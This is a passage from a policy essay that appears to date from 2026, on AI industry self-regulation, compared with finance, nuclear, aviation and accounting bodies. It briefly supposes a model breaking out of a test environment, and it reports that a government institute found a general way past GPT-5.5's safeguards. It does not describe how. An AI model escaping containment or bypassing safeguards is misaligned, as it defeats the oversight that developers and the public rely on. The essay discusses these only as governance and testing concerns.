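The planned authority has narrower support than the accord. The reports name only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as its founders. By signing the accord, Meta and xAI accepted outside auditors in principle, but they did not commit to following rules written by three competitors. If the authority required two months of testing and only its founders complied, xAI could use those two months to win their customers, and the founders would soon want a shorter test.

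The authority might influence some non-members through the auditors it certifies. If its list of approved auditors became the accepted one, Meta would find it awkward to hire an auditor who wasn't on it for the audit it promised the White House. This would spread the authority's standards for auditors, though not necessarily its tests for models.

The laws apply to companies based on what they do, whether or not they have signed anything. SB 53 and the RAISE Act can apply to Microsoft and Amazon if they train large enough models, and the EU's rules apply to a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe. A developer that refuses to join the authority must still obey these laws, but unless a regulator intervenes, it could release a model that the authority's members would have held back for more testing.

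## Does the evidence carry over to AI?

The case for letting AI developers regulate themselves borrows heavily from other industries. It has four premises:

1. Self-regulation has held up where certain features were present, such as law in reserve, independent judges and outside audits.
2. Those features made it hold up, and not something else about the industries that had them.
3. AI developers can adopt the same features.
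4. Features of this kind can contain the harm that AI might do.

If all four premises are true, AI developers could regulate themselves successfully, but the argument fails if any one is false. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent.

### Good design and good incentives

Schemes with these features seem to have a better record, although the pattern is inconsistent. The Press Complaints Commission failed even though most of its members were outsiders, while INPO, the nuclear operators' body, has done well despite keeping its grades secret and having a board of industry executives. Technology companies offer few successes. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, names only one possible exception to their poor record, the Japanese gaming industry.

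It is harder to show that the design features caused the success, because an industry that profits from good conduct is also more willing to accept strict rules. Suppose 100 industries set up schemes, and good conduct is profitable in half of them. Of those 50, 40 choose a strong design with independent judges and audits, compared with 10 of the other 50. Suppose also that design makes no difference, and that schemes succeed 70 per cent of the time where good conduct is profitable and 20 per cent where it isn't. Strong designs would still succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for weak ones.

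| | Successes where good conduct pays | Successes where it doesn't | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong design | 28 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 60% |
| Weak design | 7 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 30% |

Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that a strong design doubles the chance of success.

The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem for audits by choosing plants at random, but a regulator there could already close polluting plants. Nobody has run a similar experiment on independent judges or the threat of expulsion.

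Government oversight may be another reason self-regulation has worked in American stockbroking. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how authority over brokers gradually moved from private bodies to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which went from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". It considers some of that shift justified because these bodies have so much power over firms. If FINRA works, it does so partly because a public agency oversees it, and a private AI authority would have no such agency.

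### What a small industry can adopt

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so these companies should be easier to watch than the many thousands of small traders in advertising. They can also negotiate common rules more easily, and it would be easy to notice if one left the agreement.

AI developers are also racing one another. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Executives can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to go first. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, therefore calls for a self-regulatory body under federal supervision. This would need a law, which developers can't pass themselves, and President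 Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

Foreign developers would be harder to bring into a self-regulatory scheme, especially those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A standards body could refuse to approve such a model, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the outsiders are. Suppose each of eight developers has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and strict rules would cut that to 0.2 per cent. Without the rules, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 15 per cent. If six developers follow the rules, it falls to about 5 per cent, and if all eight do, to 1.6 per cent. Partial coverage is well worth having in this example, but the two outsiders create about three quarters of the remaining risk. People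 can't escape a catastrophe by avoiding the outsiders' models, the way British shoppers can avoid eggs without the Lion mark.

Independent audits also need people who can test frontier models properly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two former government AI advisers and a colleague call such people the scarcest resource, because private companies increasingly employ them. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of a standards body's money, so that the body can afford these people and enough computing power for large tests. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding with the market for credit ratings, in which bond issuers paid the agencies that graded their bonds. It proposes spending companies' money on shared testing tools and paying for the writing of standards entirely from other sources.

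An AI self-regulator may make some findings that are too dangerous to publish. If it tested every frontier model, it might discover a new way to attack a power grid, and it would attract spies. FINRA has never had to guard an examination result for national security reasons. Most self-regulatory bodies also rely on bad publicity as a penalty, which doesn't work if the finding is secret.

INPO can do its job with secret grades because others can act on what it knows. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. An AI authority could likewise pass secret findings to a government agency if one had the power to act on them.

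### Harm that comes before the complaint

A complaints system responds after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable for a misleading advertisement but not for an AI model that helps someone start an epidemic. The first buyers of a useless lamp lose a little money, and a ruling protects later buyers.

Dangerous industries have found ways to act before an accident happens. INPO's inspectors look for faults in working reactors, and an airliner needs a safety certificate before it carries passengers. Simpson and colleagues argue that industry bodies have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that similar bodies could use AI companies' expertise and money.

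The aviation industry also learns from small failures. European law requires people in the industry to report certain safety incidents, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats this information sharing as a possible model for AI. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, so pilots have a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

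AI developers could do something similar. If a model broke out of a test environment, its developer could tell competitors how it happened before their models did the same. This would help most if serious accidents resemble earlier near misses, and much less if the danger first appears in a more capable model.

However, neither industry relies on self-regulation alone, and Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators. Aviation also shows the risk of leaving too much to the manufacturer. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the American regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees.

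Inspecting an AI model is also harder than inspecting a reactor, because experts disagree about what to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* acknowledges that there is more disagreement about this for AI than for aircraft or medicines, and that audits before release can't easily keep up with how quickly AI changes. INPO can visit a plant every two years because a reactor changes slowly. Google has proposed that developers submit models up to thirty days before release, but this would still miss harm during training or internal use.

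Passing a test gives limited reassurance too. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a weapon in 300 different ways, and it refuses every time. They can be 95 per cent confident only that it would help with fewer than about 1 per cent of such requests. If criminals made 10,000 requests, it might still help with almost 100 of them. Even this estimate holds only if the criminals ask in the same ways as the testers and the model behaves the same in use as in the test.

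These problems are less severe for the theft of a model's weights. A thief would use many of the same methods as someone stealing other valuable secrets, so auditors have a better idea of what to check. RAND studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to find lessons for AI. It doubts that voluntary security commitments are enough under competitive pressure, but warns that overly strict requirements could shut out small companies. Self-regulation still looks more promising for protecting weights than for judging whether a new model could cause a catastrophe.

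### Who should write the standards

Some people support private standards more because they distrust government than because they trust the companies. Gadinis (2026) points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. A new AI regulator would therefore be only as independent as the White House allowed.

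Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks developers already have much of what they need to regulate themselves. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses of AI, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. The industry still lacks a written standard and independent auditors to check that companies meet it.

His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and they ran it themselves for 25 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over, whose full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Public regulators later gained a veto over who sat on the board, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

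This is a good answer to the objection that industry money always makes standards weak. But the reform took 28 years and needed pressure from a public regulator, which is hard to reconcile with Gadinis's distrust of public regulators. Written standards also don't guarantee honest audits. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts, and Congress responded by creating a board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission, to inspect auditors.

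The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes the September accord as a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends a FINRA-style body on the grounds that AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. But a private body that can improve its rules quickly can weaken them just as quickly.

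Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects less to rules than to who would write them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls the large American developers a cartel that wants exemptions from competition law in the name of safety. He cites Europe's car manufacturers, which won an antitrust exemption in 1985 by arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

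His other precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies a special status and published no criteria for how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. An AI authority that certifies auditors could repeat both mistakes by keeping its list of auditors closed and letting the companies they audit pay them.

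Gomez has an interest in this debate, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. His argument is also weaker against a rule that covers only the most powerful models, because it would exempt most small developers. But whoever set the threshold could choose one that hurt a rival. Publishing the criteria and having a board that the large developers did not control would address much of his complaint.

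In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies should have a narrow role but "never the entire thing". He also worries about a system that entrenches a few large companies at the public's expense. The 2008 crisis gives another reason for caution, because a bank's risks could look acceptable on their own while many banks were exposed to the same falling house prices. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one AI model, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once, even if each had followed its own safety procedures.

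In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026), Steele's colleague at the Roosevelt Institute, calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. An industry body can be expert and honest and still ignore harms that its members don't consider important, such as lost jobs.

Even people inside the industry have doubted that self-regulation is enough. Hadfield and Clark, who worked with OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, warned in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that relying on it too heavily would leave AI companies unaccountable to the public. They proposed that governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators of their choice.

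Other proposals divide oversight by type of risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews suggestions that publicly supervised private auditors should check companies' management and security, while a public body tests models for the most serious dangers. Private auditors would then work where the standards are clearest, and the hardest judgements would not be left to people the companies pay.

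It would also require a government that can test frontier models. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to this, according to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Britain's experience is more encouraging. Gadinis reports that its AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a general method of getting past the model's safeguards and published the result. But OpenAI had given the institute access, and a company can withdraw such access after an unwelcome report.
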